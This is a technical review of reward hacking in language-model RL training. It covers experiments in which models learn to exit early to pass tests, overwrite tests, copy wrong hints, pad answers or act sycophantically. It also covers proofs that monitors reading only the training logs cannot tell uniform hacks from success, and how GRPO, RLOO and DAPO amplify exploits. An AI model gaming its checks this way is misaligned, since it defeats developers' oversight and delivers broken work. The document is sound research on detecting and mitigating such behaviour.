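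| Hidden word | Share of responses with the word before training | Steps until half of responses had it |
|---|---|---|
| Tuesday | 0.16% | More than 100 (47.7% at step 100) |
| Copper | 0.31% | 45 |
| Ocean | 0.47% | 44 |
| Midnight | 1.56% | 18 |
| Forgotten | 7.81% | 11 |
| Whisper | 83.59% | 0 |

Prime Intellect concludes that rarity delays a hack but doesn't prevent it, however low its starting rate. The data support this down to a starting rate of 0.16%, but don't cover exploits that the model produces once in a million attempts. All six starting rates are multiples of 1/640, which suggests that the rate for "Tuesday" is based on a single occurrence. Six words are also too few to establish the shape of the curve.

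Four of these words spread from below 8% to half of responses within 45 steps. In runs this fast, rlwatch's default baseline (steps 51 to 70) would fall after the peak.

The speed also depended on the official task. In another set of runs, the hidden word was "silver" and the developers varied how they scored the writing constraints. When a response had to satisfy every constraint to earn any official reward, almost none did, and half of the responses contained "silver" after 38 steps. Reaching that share took 47 or 51 steps when the task was so easy that every response earned full marks, and 58 and 77 steps in two versions where the model could gradually improve its official score. Prime Intellect attributes this to competition between the two rewards. If all rollouts earn the same official score, only the hidden word makes their rewards differ, so it determines the advantages.

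This competition can make a sensible precaution backfire. The company banned any word containing the letter "v", which ruled out "silver". The ban also made the official task harder, so the hack spread more readily.

In every run where the hack spread, the variance of the hidden reward within groups peaked at most two steps from the point where the word's share of responses reached half and stayed there. At the peak, the word appeared in 34% to 58% of responses, and the variance later fell to zero. The peak's location is largely a matter of arithmetic, but the word went from almost no use to about half of responses in roughly 20 steps, so the warning can be short.

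The exploit would be harder to see in an ordinary run, because nobody logs an exploit as a separate reward. If the hidden word accounts for 20% of the total reward, it adds at most 0.2² × 0.25 = 0.01 to the total's variance, apart from any correlation with the official score. Normal variation in that score could easily hide a change this small.

### Training choices that bring the takeover forward

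*SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) provides the most extensive measurements of timing. It covers 325 runs on programming problems, with 33 combinations of settings and more than 19 million rollouts. In most runs the model could replace the tests with its own, and in 20 runs it could hard-code the answers to visible examples. The paper records the first step at which at least half of the rollouts hacked and calls it the onset. "Halfway step" is a clearer name, because the hack has already spread widely by then.

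Policies that hacked more often before training did not reliably reach the halfway step sooner. Some took longer, and repeated runs with the same settings also differed. This qualifies Prime Intellect's result that the initial hacking rate was a good predictor as long as the model and task stayed the same.

The halfway step came earlier with more rollouts per prompt. Deng and colleagues tested 16, 32 and 64, and suggest that larger groups are more likely to contain a rare hack, which training can then reinforce. If a hack has a 0.16% chance of appearing in each rollout, the chance that it appears at least once is 2.5% in 16 rollouts and 9.7% in 64. But a step with 64 rollouts per prompt uses four times as much data as a step with 16, so reaching the halfway point in fewer steps does not necessarily take fewer rollouts.

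The order of the problems also mattered. Starting with easy problems, a common practice, led to an earlier takeover than many other orders. Deng and colleagues suspect this is because the hard problems come at the end, when few correct solutions remain to compete with the hack. With four orders designed to delay hacking, training reached the halfway step 96.6% later on average than with four ordinary ones, and accuracy before that step was 4.7% higher in relative terms.

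The researchers chose those four orders with a simulator, also called SimHack. For each problem, it tracks the probabilities of a correct answer, a hack and any other response. It repeatedly draws simulated rollouts and updates the probabilities, and a result on one problem can shift the probabilities on all the others. The researchers fitted it to ten runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter model, then predicted the median halfway step of a 4-billion-parameter model. The average error across eight combinations of settings was 11.3%. Five real runs of the larger model gave an error of 23.5%.

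Both errors were exactly zero for one combination, which had a lower learning rate. This suggests that those runs never reached the halfway step, because the researchers recorded the last step of training for runs that didn't. If so, the result agrees with Li and colleagues' finding that smaller steps restrain a hack, but it also makes the simulator's average error look slightly better.

In the runs with visible examples, incorrect algorithms that happened to fit the examples were fairly common at first and hard-coding was much rarer, but hard-coding eventually dominated. Universality is again a plausible reason, because copying the expected outputs works on every problem, while a flawed algorithm helps with only one.

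### Exploits that stop partway

Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) found a different pattern in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*. They studied three kinds of exploit in language models: agreeing with users who are wrong (sycophancy), writing needlessly long answers, and gaming programming tests. A learned reward model scored the responses, and a separate classifier, the Auditor, used the reward model's internal activations to distinguish exploits from good answers.

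During training, a growing share of outputs moved into the high-reward region that the Auditor associates with exploitation. The share reached 26% for sycophancy, 40% for length and 42% for programming. Beigi and colleagues describe this as a drifting subpopulation rather than a shift of the whole policy.

Other figures in the same study suggest a broader change. In standard training of Llama 3.1 8B without the study's defence, GPT-4 classified 56.9% of programming responses as gaming the tests, and the average answer in the length experiment grew from 142 to 341 tokens. If 60% of answers had kept their original length, the rest would have had to average about 640 tokens. The size of the subpopulation therefore depends on where one draws the boundary. Even so, none of these measurements shows the near-total takeover that Khalifa and colleagues observed, or that Moya and colleagues observed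 when the hack share rose from 56.2% to 97.8% within 20 small training rounds.

Several conditions could explain the difference, though no experiment has varied them one at a time. Sycophancy raises reward only when the user holds a mistaken view, so it works on fewer prompts than an early exit. A learned reward model also gives honest answers high scores. In a sample of high-reward responses, genuine answers averaged 0.91 and exploits 0.89, so the difference in reward would do little to make training replace one with the other. Beigi and colleagues also used KL penalties of 0.05 to 0.1 in their own method, against a default of 0.001 in SimHack, and a stronger penalty pulls training towards the filter, which preserves the original mix. The hacked share was also reportedly still growing, so it might have risen further with longer training.

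An exploit that stops spreading partway is easier to catch in principle. At shares of 26% to 42%, the mixture term h(1 − h)d² is between 77% and 97% of its maximum, and it stays there instead of disappearing after 20 steps. But if exploits earn almost the same reward as good answers, d is close to zero, and even a permanent mixture adds little to the variance.

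## Why the training record cannot tell a uniform hack from success

The alarms described so far use little more than the rewards. A training program can also save every response, gradient and version of the model, but Moya and colleagues proved that no one can tell even from this complete record whether a run contains hacks without some added knowledge about which responses are correct.

### Correct responses, hacks and rejected responses

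The proof concerns a pass/fail verifier that stays the same throughout training. For a prompt x and a response y, the verifier assigns a reward R(x, y) of 1 or 0. A separate label c(x, y), which training never uses, is 1 if the response is correct and 0 otherwise. Moya and colleagues also assume that the verifier accepts every correct response, so c ≤ R. Each response then falls into one of three groups.

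| Group | R | c | Calendar example | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1 | 1 | A program that merges the bookings | g |
| Hack | 1 | 0 | A program that exits early | h |
| Rejected | 0 | 0 | A program that fails a test | 1 − g − h |

The acceptance rate, a = g + h, is also the average reward. The hack share h is the fraction of all rollouts that are hacks, and the *hacked share*, q = h/a, is the fraction of accepted rollouts that are hacks. If 40% of programs pass and half of those exit early, h is 20% and q is 50%. Under a uniform hack, both are close to 1.

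### When reward rises and correctness falls

Correct responses make up the part of the accepted responses that are not hacks, so g = a(1 − q). Writing a prime for the rate of change during training gives

g′ = (1 − q)a′ − aq′

The term (1 − q)a′ is the correctness gained because the verifier accepts more responses, and aq′ is the correctness lost because more of the accepted responses are hacks. Correctness falls whenever aq′ > (1 − q)a′. For example, if acceptance rises from 60% to 62% while the share of accepted responses that are hacks rises from 30% to 33%, the reward curve rises two points even though the share of correct responses falls from 42% to about 41.5%.

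Moya and colleagues study an idealized form of training called gradient flow, which uses exact gradients and infinitely small steps. Under gradient flow, the average reward never falls. The inequality therefore holds at some moment if and only if the run contains reward hacking as Skalse and colleagues define it.

Whether the hacked share grows depends on how the three groups are related inside the model. Let s_G, s_H and s_N be the directions in which the parameters would have to move to make correct, hacked and rejected responses more likely (the gradients of the groups' log-probabilities). The logarithm of the ratio h/g then changes at the rate

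a(1 − a) · [ (s_H − s_G)·(s_G − s_N) + q‖s_H − s_G‖² ]

The term with q is the *hack bias*. It is never negative. Hacks contribute to each update in proportion to their share of the accepted responses, so the push toward more hacks grows with the hacked share. The other term is *leakage*. It is positive when the change that favours correct responses over rejected ones also favours hacks over correct ones. Suppose the failing calendar programs are long and muddled and the working ones are shorter. Training then favours short programs, including the early exit, which is shorter still. Leakage can also be negative, and if it is negative enough, the hacked share shrinks.

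The factor a(1 − a), the variance of pass/fail rewards, approaches zero as the acceptance rate a approaches 1. Unless the directions themselves become very large, saturation therefore tends to preserve the mix of correct and hacked responses the run has reached. This fits Li and colleagues' multiplication experiments.

Moya and colleagues tested the growth condition on contextual bandits, simple learning problems in which the policy picks one response from a fixed list for each prompt. Each of the eight prompts had 16 correct, 16 hacked and 16 rejected responses, and the initial acceptance rate was two thirds. When hacks initially made up 10% of accepted responses, reward and correctness rose together. At 30%, correctness rose and later fell, and at 50% it fell throughout.

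The researchers then kept the initial hacked share at 30% and changed only the features of the rejected responses. The hack bias started at 1.2 in every case. With a leakage of +1, correctness soon began to fall. With −1 it fell later, and with −3 it rose for as long as they measured it. The features of responses that received no reward determined whether the run ended in hacking, so a developer could not have predicted the outcome even from the exact initial share of hacks.

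### Two developers with identical logs

Suppose two developers train the same model on the calendar prompts with the same verifier and the same random seed. One wants programs that merge bookings, and the other wants only a process that exits with code 0. For the second developer, every accepted response is correct.

The developers of the two runs have different aims, but those aims are not an input to training. Both runs start from the same model, so they sample the same responses. The verifier then returns the same rewards and the optimizer makes the same update, so the models are still identical at the start of the next step. By induction, the two records are identical at every step.

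Any monitor that reads only the record must produce the same result for both developers. If early exits occur, an alarm is correct for the first developer but false for the second. Randomness in training or in the monitor does not change this, because the argument applies to each set of random choices separately. On average, the monitor's detection rate in the run with hacks therefore equals its false-alarm rate in the run without them. A monitor that catches the early exit 90% of the time would also raise a false alarm on the second developer's model 90% of the time.

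In this proof, the record contains everything the program can compute from the prompts, responses, rewards and parameters, including reward variance, entropy and KL drift, so more detailed logging does not weaken the result. The result holds whatever share of responses use the hack, not only when the hack is uniform. A variance alarm that goes off halfway through the hack's spread is useful only because its designer expects variance to behave differently during honest learning.

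### Why knowing that hacks exist is not enough

Moya and colleagues show that even if a developer is sure some accepted responses are hacks, the training record is not guaranteed to reveal which ones. If a labelling of the accepted responses includes both correct responses and hacks, swapping the two labels throughout gives another labelling that agrees with the verifier just as well and produces the same record. In the calendar task, the swapped labelling treats the early exits as correct and the working programs as hacks.

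For any single response, a monitor's guess is right under one labelling and wrong under the other. Its error probabilities under the two labellings therefore add up to 1, so the larger is at least 50%, which is no better than tossing a coin.

The swap also defeats attempts to repair the run without identifying individual hacks. Moya and colleagues call a repair *selective* if it makes hacks less likely without making correct responses less likely. An update that is selective under the original labelling reduces the likelihood of responses that the swapped labelling marks as correct. So no method that uses only the record can guarantee a selective repair under every labelling that fits the verifier.

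This limit applies to several penalties that developers use against reward hacking. One discourages policies whose reward would change sharply after a small change in the parameters. Moya and colleagues tested this penalty under both labellings in the bandit experiments. Without the penalty, training was selective at none of the recorded times under the original labelling and at all of them under the swapped one. With the penalty at its highest weight, training was selective less than 25% of the time under the original labelling and never under the swapped one. Tuning the weight changed which labelling benefited, and the training record does not show which labelling is true.

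A KL penalty limits how far the policy moves but not whether it moves toward hacks. If training starts at the reference model with acceptance rate a₀, gradient flow with penalty weight β keeps the divergence K from that model at or below (1 − a₀)/β, and the hack share can change by at most √(K/2). With a₀ = 0.3 and β = 0.1, the limit on K is 7 and the limit on the change in hack share is about 1.9, which is uninformative because a share cannot change by more than 1. Guaranteeing a change of at most ten percentage points would take a β of 35, which would leave the model little room to learn the task.

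### What knowledge from outside the run changes

These results rule out a guarantee that holds for every labelling consistent with the verifier, but they do not imply that every monitor fails on every task. Anyone who opens a calendar program and finds only a line that exits can reject the labelling under which that program is correct. The program is in the record, but the reader has to know from elsewhere what a calendar program should do.

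Entropy and KL drift depend on outside knowledge in the same way. Both are computed from the record, and they help tell a hack from success only when combined with an expectation, such as that correct programs for 64 different problems should differ from one another. This evidence is only as reliable as the expectation, which would be wrong for a task whose correct answers are all short and alike.

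*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) makes a similar argument, using a household robot that discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and produces the maximum reward. If any kind of sensor error is possible, the robot cannot rule out that the shower reward is genuine and the reward for baking cakes is faulty. Every possible true reward has a mirror image that produces the same observations, and a strategy that does well under one does badly under the other. In the worst case, any strategy therefore loses at least half as much true reward as the worst strategy would.

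Everitt and colleagues also found that, to avoid the problem, the robot must be able to learn the shower's value while standing somewhere else. One vantage point known to be reliable is enough. Without one, a majority vote among more than 2k vantage points gives the right value if at most k of them are faulty. In a language-model run, a correctness check independent of the training verifier plays the same role.

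Sometimes knowing what form a good answer should take is enough to detect a hack. Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, studied problems in which a model must infer a general rule from labelled examples. The verifier checked only the labels, so a model could pass by listing them one by one. Restating the problem in a logically equivalent form breaks such shortcuts but not a genuine rule. In controlled training runs, checking only the labels produced shortcuts, and requiring consistency across equivalent problems eliminated them.

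In the access-rule experiments, Arunkumar and colleagues predicted before training that the flawed verifier would lead to padded explanations. In the two main runs with that verifier, the average number of cited features reached 7.5 and 8.6. Within the first third of training, the counts were already outside the range seen in runs with other verifiers. The explanations were not unusually long, so a monitor for response length would have missed the change. Counting cited features revealed it because the researchers knew which mistake to look for.

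They also tested each verifier before training, on prepared explanations of known quality. The verifier that checked only the final word preferred the worse of two explanations 50.4% of the time, counting a tie as half, which is no better than chance. The verifier that ignored padding preferred the worse one 20.8% of the time. A developer can run this kind of test without a policy, but needs examples that someone has already judged correctly.

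### Verifiers that reject correct answers or change during a run

The assumption that a verifier accepts every correct response is often false. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of verifier errors. In mathematics, at least 99% of the answers that rule-based checkers accept are correct, but the checkers accept only 86% to 93% of correct answers. One audit of 226,000 rejected responses found that 38.5% were correct and had been rejected mostly because of problems handling language, formatting or notation. Tests for computer programs tend instead to accept incorrect programs, so the assumption is more accurate for them.

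Dropping the assumption does not help the monitor, because it allows more labellings while still allowing the pairs used in the proofs. It also adds another explanation for a rising reward. A model can learn to put its answers in the format the checker expects, as Gupta and Joshi report of policies that learned to add a box around the answer. The reward then rises although the model solves no more problems than before.

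The proofs also require the verifier and the mix of prompts to stay fixed. In practice, developers add tests or move on to harder problems during a run, which changes the acceptance rate even if the model stays the same. If a developer adds a test that rejects the early exit but accepts correct programs, the reward collapses at that step, which shows that the earlier passes were hacks. The developer has then added new information about correctness, and the limits apply again to whatever the revised verifier still accepts.

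A fixed verifier's error rate can change as the policy changes. Gupta and Joshi cite a verifier that, without access to reference answers, rejected 68% of a weak model's wrong responses but only 17% of a stronger model's. This is compatible with the theory, in which the verifier's rules stay the same while the policy moves toward errors the verifier accepts. An error rate measured on responses from before training can therefore be far too low by the end of training.

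### A language model that copies a wrong hint

Moya and colleagues tested whether the predictions hold outside idealized training by training Qwen2-0.5B, a language model with about half a billion parameters, to replace digits. Each prompt gives a rule for replacing each of the digits 1 and 2. For example, if 1 becomes 21 and 2 becomes 12, the input 122112 becomes 211212212112. The verifier checks only the last two digits of the answer. Every prompt also contains a hint whose last two digits are right and whose first ten contain at least one error, so a model that copies the hint passes without solving the problem.

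Before reinforcement learning, the researchers fine-tuned the model on a mixture of 30% correct solutions, 30% copied hints and 40% answers that the verifier rejects. They then ran GRPO without a KL penalty for 20 rounds, each with two prompts and eight responses per prompt.

| Share of test responses | Before GRPO | After GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted by the verifier | 69.5% | 99.4% |
| Correct | 30.5% | 2.2% |
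| Hacks | 39.1% | 97.2% |

Acceptance rose and correctness fell in all five repetitions. With a different fine-tuning mixture, correctness fell from 31.2% to 0.5%. The variance of the rewards fell from about 0.21 to 0.006, so a variance alarm would have had little to detect.

The experiment was built to make hacking easy. The hint works on every prompt, the model had practised copying it, and hacks already outnumbered correct answers. Each final figure is also based on 128 responses per repetition. The result shows that near-perfect reward can coincide with almost complete failure, but not how often this happens in ordinary runs.

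### Using audits to correct the training

An audit supplies the missing label by checking whether an accepted response is correct. Moya and colleagues used such labels to change the training update. The simplest version estimates ∇h, the direction that makes hacks more likely, and moves the parameters the opposite way. This can also make correct responses less likely, because they depend on the same parameters.

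*Projected audit correction* first removes the part of that direction that would change the acceptance rate:

correction = −λ [ ∇h − (∇a·∇h / ‖∇a‖²) ∇a ]

Here λ sets the strength of the correction, and ∇a is the direction that raises acceptance. The correction leaves acceptance unchanged for a very small step. Accepted responses are either correct or hacked, so any probability that the correction takes from hacks must go to correct responses. The hack share falls when the correction pushes against hacks more strongly than the verifier's reward pushes toward them.

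The theoretical guarantee has demanding conditions. The audits must cover every hack that the policy can produce, both correct responses and hacks must have some probability, and the correction must remain strong enough as the policy changes. If all this holds, the hacked share at time t satisfies

q(t) ≤ e^(−λκt) q(0) + (D / 4λκ)(1 − e^(−λκt))

where D is an upper limit on the push toward hacks and κ measures how effective the correction is. The initial hacked share fades away, but a constant push can leave a remainder of up to D/4λκ.

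Auditing only some of the accepted responses can also work if each one has a known chance of being selected. If that chance is one in four, each hack found counts four times, which makes the estimate of ∇h right on average but noisier. The table shows the results for the digit task, including those for the simpler correction that skips the projection.

| Accepted responses audited | Correct, projected | Correct, without projection |
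|---|---|---|
| All | 97.2% | 98.4% |
| Half | 93.9% | 97.2% |
| A quarter | 95.2% | 96.1% |

With a quarter of accepted responses audited, projected correction needed an average of 72 audits per run and left hacks at 4.4% of responses. The projection raised correctness sooner but did not improve the final result. After five rounds with full auditing, correctness reached 85.0% in the projected version and 65.6% in the simpler version. All the audit labels were exact, which human reviewers cannot guarantee.

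Correctness labels are not always enough to control hacking. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) describes runs in which a model could overwrite its tests. Hacking still broke out in four of ten runs when every rollout that the true labels identified as a hack was discarded. A rollout counted as a hack only if it overwrote a test and lacked a full correct solution. Responses that overwrote the test but also solved the problem therefore stayed in training and kept earning rewards, while the discarded ones received no penalty. Audit correction penalizes the hacks it finds, but it too would leave a correct solution with an overwritten test unpenalized. The digit task could not reveal this weakness, because a response there cannot both copy the wrong digits and be correct.

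Moya and colleagues started the correction from a mixture of correct and hacked responses, and their method works less well once a hack is uniform. As h approaches 1, small changes to the parameters have almost no effect on it, so ∇h shrinks toward zero and the condition on the correction's strength fails. Their implementation measures each audit label relative to the other labels in its group. If all 16 responses in a round are hacks and all are audited, the labels are identical, so the correction is zero, as are the advantages. If only a quarter are audited, the labels differ only by chance, but the program still scales the resulting random direction up to a full step.

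A correct response in the batch would give training a usable direction again. But if the policy still produces one correct response in every thousand attempts, only about one round in 63 would contain one.

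## Training with groups: GRPO, Dr. GRPO, RLOO and DAPO

The common group-based algorithms all stop learning from a group's rewards once they are all equal, but until then they reinforce a hack by very different amounts. DAPO also removes groups with equal rewards from the batch, which changes what the logged statistics mean.

### Four formulas

GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization) comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on training a model to do mathematics. The older algorithm PPO trains a second network to estimate a baseline. GRPO instead uses the average reward of a group of responses to the same prompt. It subtracts this average from each response's reward, then divides the result by the group's standard deviation, σ.

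*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) dropped the division and called the result Dr. GRPO, for "GRPO Done Right". *Back to Basics* (2024) applied RLOO (REINFORCE Leave-One-Out) to language models. RLOO compares each rollout with the average of the others in its group. *DAPO* (ByteDance and Tsinghua University, 2025) keeps GRPO's formula but discards groups whose answers are all correct or all wrong.

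| Algorithm | Advantage of rollout i |
|---|---|
| GRPO | (rᵢ − r̄) / σ |
| Dr. GRPO | rᵢ − r̄ |
| RLOO | rᵢ − b, where b is the average reward of the other G − 1 rollouts |
| DAPO | (rᵢ − r̄) / σ, in groups with both correct and wrong answers |

RLOO and Dr. GRPO give the same advantages up to a constant factor. The rewards in a group add up to rᵢ + (G − 1)b, so

rᵢ − r̄ = rᵢ − (rᵢ + (G − 1)b)/G = ((G − 1)/G)(rᵢ − b)

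In groups of eight, every RLOO advantage is 8/7 times the Dr. GRPO advantage. A small change in the learning rate cancels the difference, as Bay and Yearick (2026) point out in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*.

The algorithms also differ in how they weight long and short responses. GRPO averages the update over the tokens of each response, so each token of a short response counts for more. Liu and colleagues show that this favours shorter correct answers and longer wrong ones. If an early exit takes 10 tokens and a working program takes 200, each token of the exit gets 20 times the weight, although both programs earn a reward of 1. Dr. GRPO removes this averaging. DAPO averages over the tokens of all responses together, so every token counts equally.

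### The same groups under each formula

In the table below, each cell gives the advantage of the higher-scoring rollouts, followed by that of the lower-scoring ones.

| Rewards in a group of eight | GRPO | Dr. GRPO | RLOO |
|---|---|---|---|
| One 1, seven 0 | +2.65, −0.38 | +0.875, −0.125 | +1.00, −0.14 |
| One +5, seven −1 | +2.65, −0.38 | +5.25, −0.75 | +6.00, −0.86 |
| Four 1, four 0 | +1.00, −1.00 | +0.50, −0.50 | +0.57, −0.57 |
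| Eight 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Seven 1.00, one 0.99 | +0.38, −2.65 | +0.00125, −0.00875 | +0.0014, −0.0100 |

The top row could be the calendar task at an early stage, when one program exits early and seven fail. GRPO gives the early exit an advantage of 2.65, and RLOO gives it 1.0. (Implementations that compute the standard deviation with G − 1 in the denominator instead of G get 2.47 for GRPO.) If the rewards are +5 and −1, GRPO still gives 2.65, because dividing by σ cancels the scale of the rewards, but RLOO gives 6.0.

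The last row shows what can happen just before a hack becomes uniform. Suppose the developer adds a small penalty for long programs. Seven rollouts exit early and earn 1.00. The eighth merges the bookings correctly but loses 0.01 for its length. GRPO gives this working program an advantage of −2.65, the same as a failing program would get if the other seven passed. Under Dr. GRPO, the advantage is −0.00875. The average reward is 0.999 and the standard deviation is 0.003, so both curves look saturated while GRPO is still strongly training the policy away from the only correct program. Trainers usually add a small constant to σ to avoid dividing by zero, but it makes little difference here unless it is close to 0.003.

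DAPO's published filter counts accepted answers, so it would discard this group. A version that discards only groups with zero reward variance would keep it and compute the same advantages as GRPO.

### When the division strengthens a hack

Dividing by σ enlarges the advantages if σ is below 1 and shrinks them if it is above 1. For pass/fail rewards, σ is at most 0.5, so the division at least doubles every advantage. If one rollout in eight hacks and gets a reward d higher than the others, σ is about 0.33d, so the division shrinks the hack's advantage only if d is greater than about 3.

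Many optimizers rescale the whole update anyway, so the size of one group's push relative to the others often matters more. Bay and Yearick calculated this size for pass/fail rewards. Suppose k of the G rollouts pass, and let s₊ and s₋ be the average directions that make the passing and failing rollouts more likely. Under GRPO, each passing rollout has an advantage of √((G − k)/k) and each failing one −√(k/(G − k)). Adding up the rollouts' contributions and dividing by G gives

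update = (√(k(G − k))/G) · (s₊ − s₋) = σ(s₊ − s₋)

Dr. GRPO does not divide by the standard deviation, so its update is σ²(s₊ − s₋). If the two reward levels are d apart instead of 1, the GRPO update stays the same, while the Dr. GRPO update is multiplied by d.

The division therefore damps a hack that adds much more reward than the ordinary differences between honest responses. It amplifies a hack that adds very little reward, because a gap of 0.01 then counts as much as the gap between passing and failing. It also gives more weight to lopsided groups. A group with one pass in eight produces an update 66% as large as an evenly split group's under GRPO, and 44% as large under Dr. GRPO.

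GRPO's total update from a group is largest when the group splits evenly, even though individual advantages reach 2.65 in a group split seven to one and only 1.0 in an evenly split group. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning, warns that GRPO puts the most emphasis on prompts that are almost decided, which is true of individual advantages but not of the total update.

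For a rare pass/fail hack, the effect of dividing by the standard deviation also depends on group size. If the hack share h is so small that a group almost never contains two hacks, the average push toward the hack is about h√(G − 1) under GRPO and h(G − 1)/G under Dr. GRPO. In groups of eight, GRPO's push is about three times as strong. Going from 16 to 64 rollouts per prompt doubles GRPO's average push but raises Dr. GRPO's by only 5%. This could help explain why Deng and colleagues saw earlier takeovers with larger groups, if their training divided by the standard deviation.

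### How often a whole group agrees

If each rollout passes independently with probability p, the chance that a group is uniform is

p^G + (1 − p)^G

Groups of eight are uniform 56% of the time if every prompt has a pass rate of 93%. If some prompts are easier than others but the average is still 93%, the share is higher. In the extreme case, 93% of prompts always pass, the rest always fail, and every group is uniform.

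Many groups are normally uniform even without hacking. Bay and Yearick applied the formula to 215,608 mathematics problems, using Llama 3.1 8B's success rates from 64 attempts at each. They found that 44% of groups would be uniform with groups of eight, and 17% with groups of 64. A verifier that checks too little can also produce uniform groups, as in the run by Arunkumar and colleagues in which 137 of 150 steps carried no signal.

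He, Sun and colleagues (2026) proposed monitoring this share in *Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization*. Their Advantage Collapse Rate is the fraction of groups whose reward standard deviation is below a tiny threshold, typically one millionth. Across 245 training configurations, its average over the first 100 steps explained 62% of the variation in final accuracy on a mathematics test. The higher the early rate, the lower the final accuracy tended to be:

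final accuracy (%) = 51.4 − 29.6 × early collapse rate

The rate is a useful warning that a run is wasting computation, but it is less useful for detecting hacks because it does not separate groups in which every response passes from groups in which every response fails. In one of He and colleagues' GRPO experiments, 24.8% of groups were all wrong and 15.2% were all correct, for a total of 40%. If a hack turned every all-wrong group into an all-correct one, the total would dip while the hack spread within those groups and then return to 40%. Logging the two shares separately would show the change, but the comparable figures in Hugging Face's trainer and verl-omni combine them.

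### What a KL penalty does when the advantages vanish

Once all advantages are zero, a KL penalty in the loss is often the only remaining influence on the policy, and it pulls the policy toward the reference model. Without the penalty, the policy stops changing.

*A brief example of reward hacking in GRPO*, a blog post, shows this pull in a small run. The author trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts in 20 characters, with a reward of minus the distance from that length and a KL weight of 0.001. The model instead learned to fill its limit of 256 tokens with random numbers. This is a poor solution, but it scores better than filling the limit with English. At one character per token, the numbers earn −236, while 256 tokens of English, at roughly four characters each, would earn about −1,000.

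Within the first hundredth of a pass through the data, all eight responses in each group had the same length, so their advantages were zero. The average reward and its standard deviation went flat. The KL divergence had risen sharply by then, and with nothing else left to optimize, training reduced it to about 0.05, where it stayed. The reward did not recover, so a falling KL curve is weak evidence that a policy has returned to its earlier behaviour. In this run, at least, the problem was visible because the reward was low. If every response used an early exit, the reward would be flat at its maximum and the problem would not be visible there.

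Even where the KL penalty does move a policy away from a hack, it pulls the policy toward everything the reference model would write, and in the calendar example 92% of those programs fail. Once a failing program appears in a group of early exits, the group's rewards are no longer all equal, and the advantages push the policy back toward the exits.

The penalty's effect also depends on where it is applied. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* explains that GRPO usually adds it to the loss, whereas RLOO usually subtracts it from each rollout's reward. With the penalty in the reward, rollouts with equal verifier scores can still have different total rewards, so their advantages need not be zero. But if all eight rollouts are the same text, their penalties are identical and the baseline cancels them, whereas a penalty in the loss would still act on that group.

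Many developers who train reasoning models now leave out the KL penalty. *DAPO* omits it because such models move far from their starting point anyway. Liu and colleagues argue that a rule-based verifier, unlike a learned reward model, does not become less accurate as the policy drifts. The early exit is a counterexample, because it gets incorrect code past a fixed test runner.

### Dynamic sampling and the statistics it changes

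DAPO's filter, called *dynamic sampling*, keeps generating until the batch contains enough groups with both correct and wrong answers. In the original experiments, which used training batches of 512 prompts, adding it raised a model's score on AIME, a mathematics competition, from 42 to 50.

Any statistic that the program computes after the filter runs won't reveal saturation. The table shows this effect for pass/fail rewards and groups of eight, assuming every prompt has the same pass rate.

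| True pass rate | Groups discarded | Prompts needed to fill a batch of 512 | Average reward after filtering | Average variance within groups after filtering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 6% | 543 | 0.32 | 0.195 |
| 93% | 56% | about 1,160 | 0.84 | 0.129 |
| 99% | 92% | about 6,600 | 0.87 | 0.112 |
| 99.9% | 99.2% | about 64,000 | 0.87 | 0.110 |

However far a hack spreads, the average reward after filtering cannot exceed 7/8, and the variance within groups cannot fall below 0.109, so it looks as if the policy still has something to learn. The number of discarded groups is more informative because it rises steeply as the pass rate approaches 100%. If nobody logs it, the time per step is a rough substitute, since generating 64,000 groups takes about 125 times as long as generating 512. A run would normally stall or reach a generation limit before generating that many groups.

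Dynamic sampling also keeps updating the policy when nearly every rollout passes. When 99% of rollouts pass, 92% of groups contribute nothing under plain GRPO. Under DAPO, every group in the batch contributes, and most contain seven passes and one failure. If the passes are early exits, each of these groups pushes the policy further toward exiting early. Bay and Yearick compared the algorithms in a simulation with 6,000 prompts, where a single number set the pass rate on each prompt. DAPO raised the pass rate on the hardest quarter of the prompts fastest, which is a disadvantage when the passes come from a hack, although it had to generate 3.5 times as many samples.

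DAPO also relaxes a limit on how fast a rare token's probability can grow. PPO and GRPO use *clipping*, which removes the incentive to change a token's probability further once it has moved too far from its value at the start of the step. With the usual limit of 20%, a token with a probability of 1% can rise to about 1.2% before clipping takes effect. DAPO raises the upper limit to 28% to encourage exploration, and this applies equally to the first token of a new proof and the first token of an exploit. If every step moved the token to its limit, rising from 1% to 50% would take about 22 steps with the usual setting and 16 with DAPO's.

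### A comparison on models that read images

In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared GRPO, RLOO and DAPO under a deliberately bad reward. They trained versions of Qwen3-VL, a model that reads images and text, with 2, 4 and 8 billion parameters. The reward was +5 for one exact refusal phrase, +1 for other responses containing "sorry" or "cannot", and −1 for anything else, with a deduction for responses over 15 words. The highest-scoring strategy was therefore to refuse every request, including harmless ones. A larger model then judged which responses were hacks.

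At all three model sizes, the hacking rate was between 48% and 53% under GRPO and between 67% and 68% under RLOO. Under DAPO, it fell from 67.2% for the smallest model to 48.5% for the middle one and 45.5% for the largest. Yao and colleagues suggest that GRPO's normalization weakens the effect of extreme rewards, while RLOO preserves it. They think DAPO's rate falls with size because its clipping allows larger models to keep their responses varied.

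The arithmetic partly supports the explanation for GRPO and RLOO. When one response in eight contains the phrase and the others earn −1, its advantage is 2.65 under GRPO and 6.0 under RLOO. For groups that contain only these two rewards, σ is between 2 and 3, so GRPO's division by σ always shrinks the advantages. In the 2-billion-parameter runs, RLOO also reached a high reward fastest and GRPO slowest. The runs lasted only two passes through 500 examples, so GRPO may have been at an earlier stage of the same takeover when training ended.

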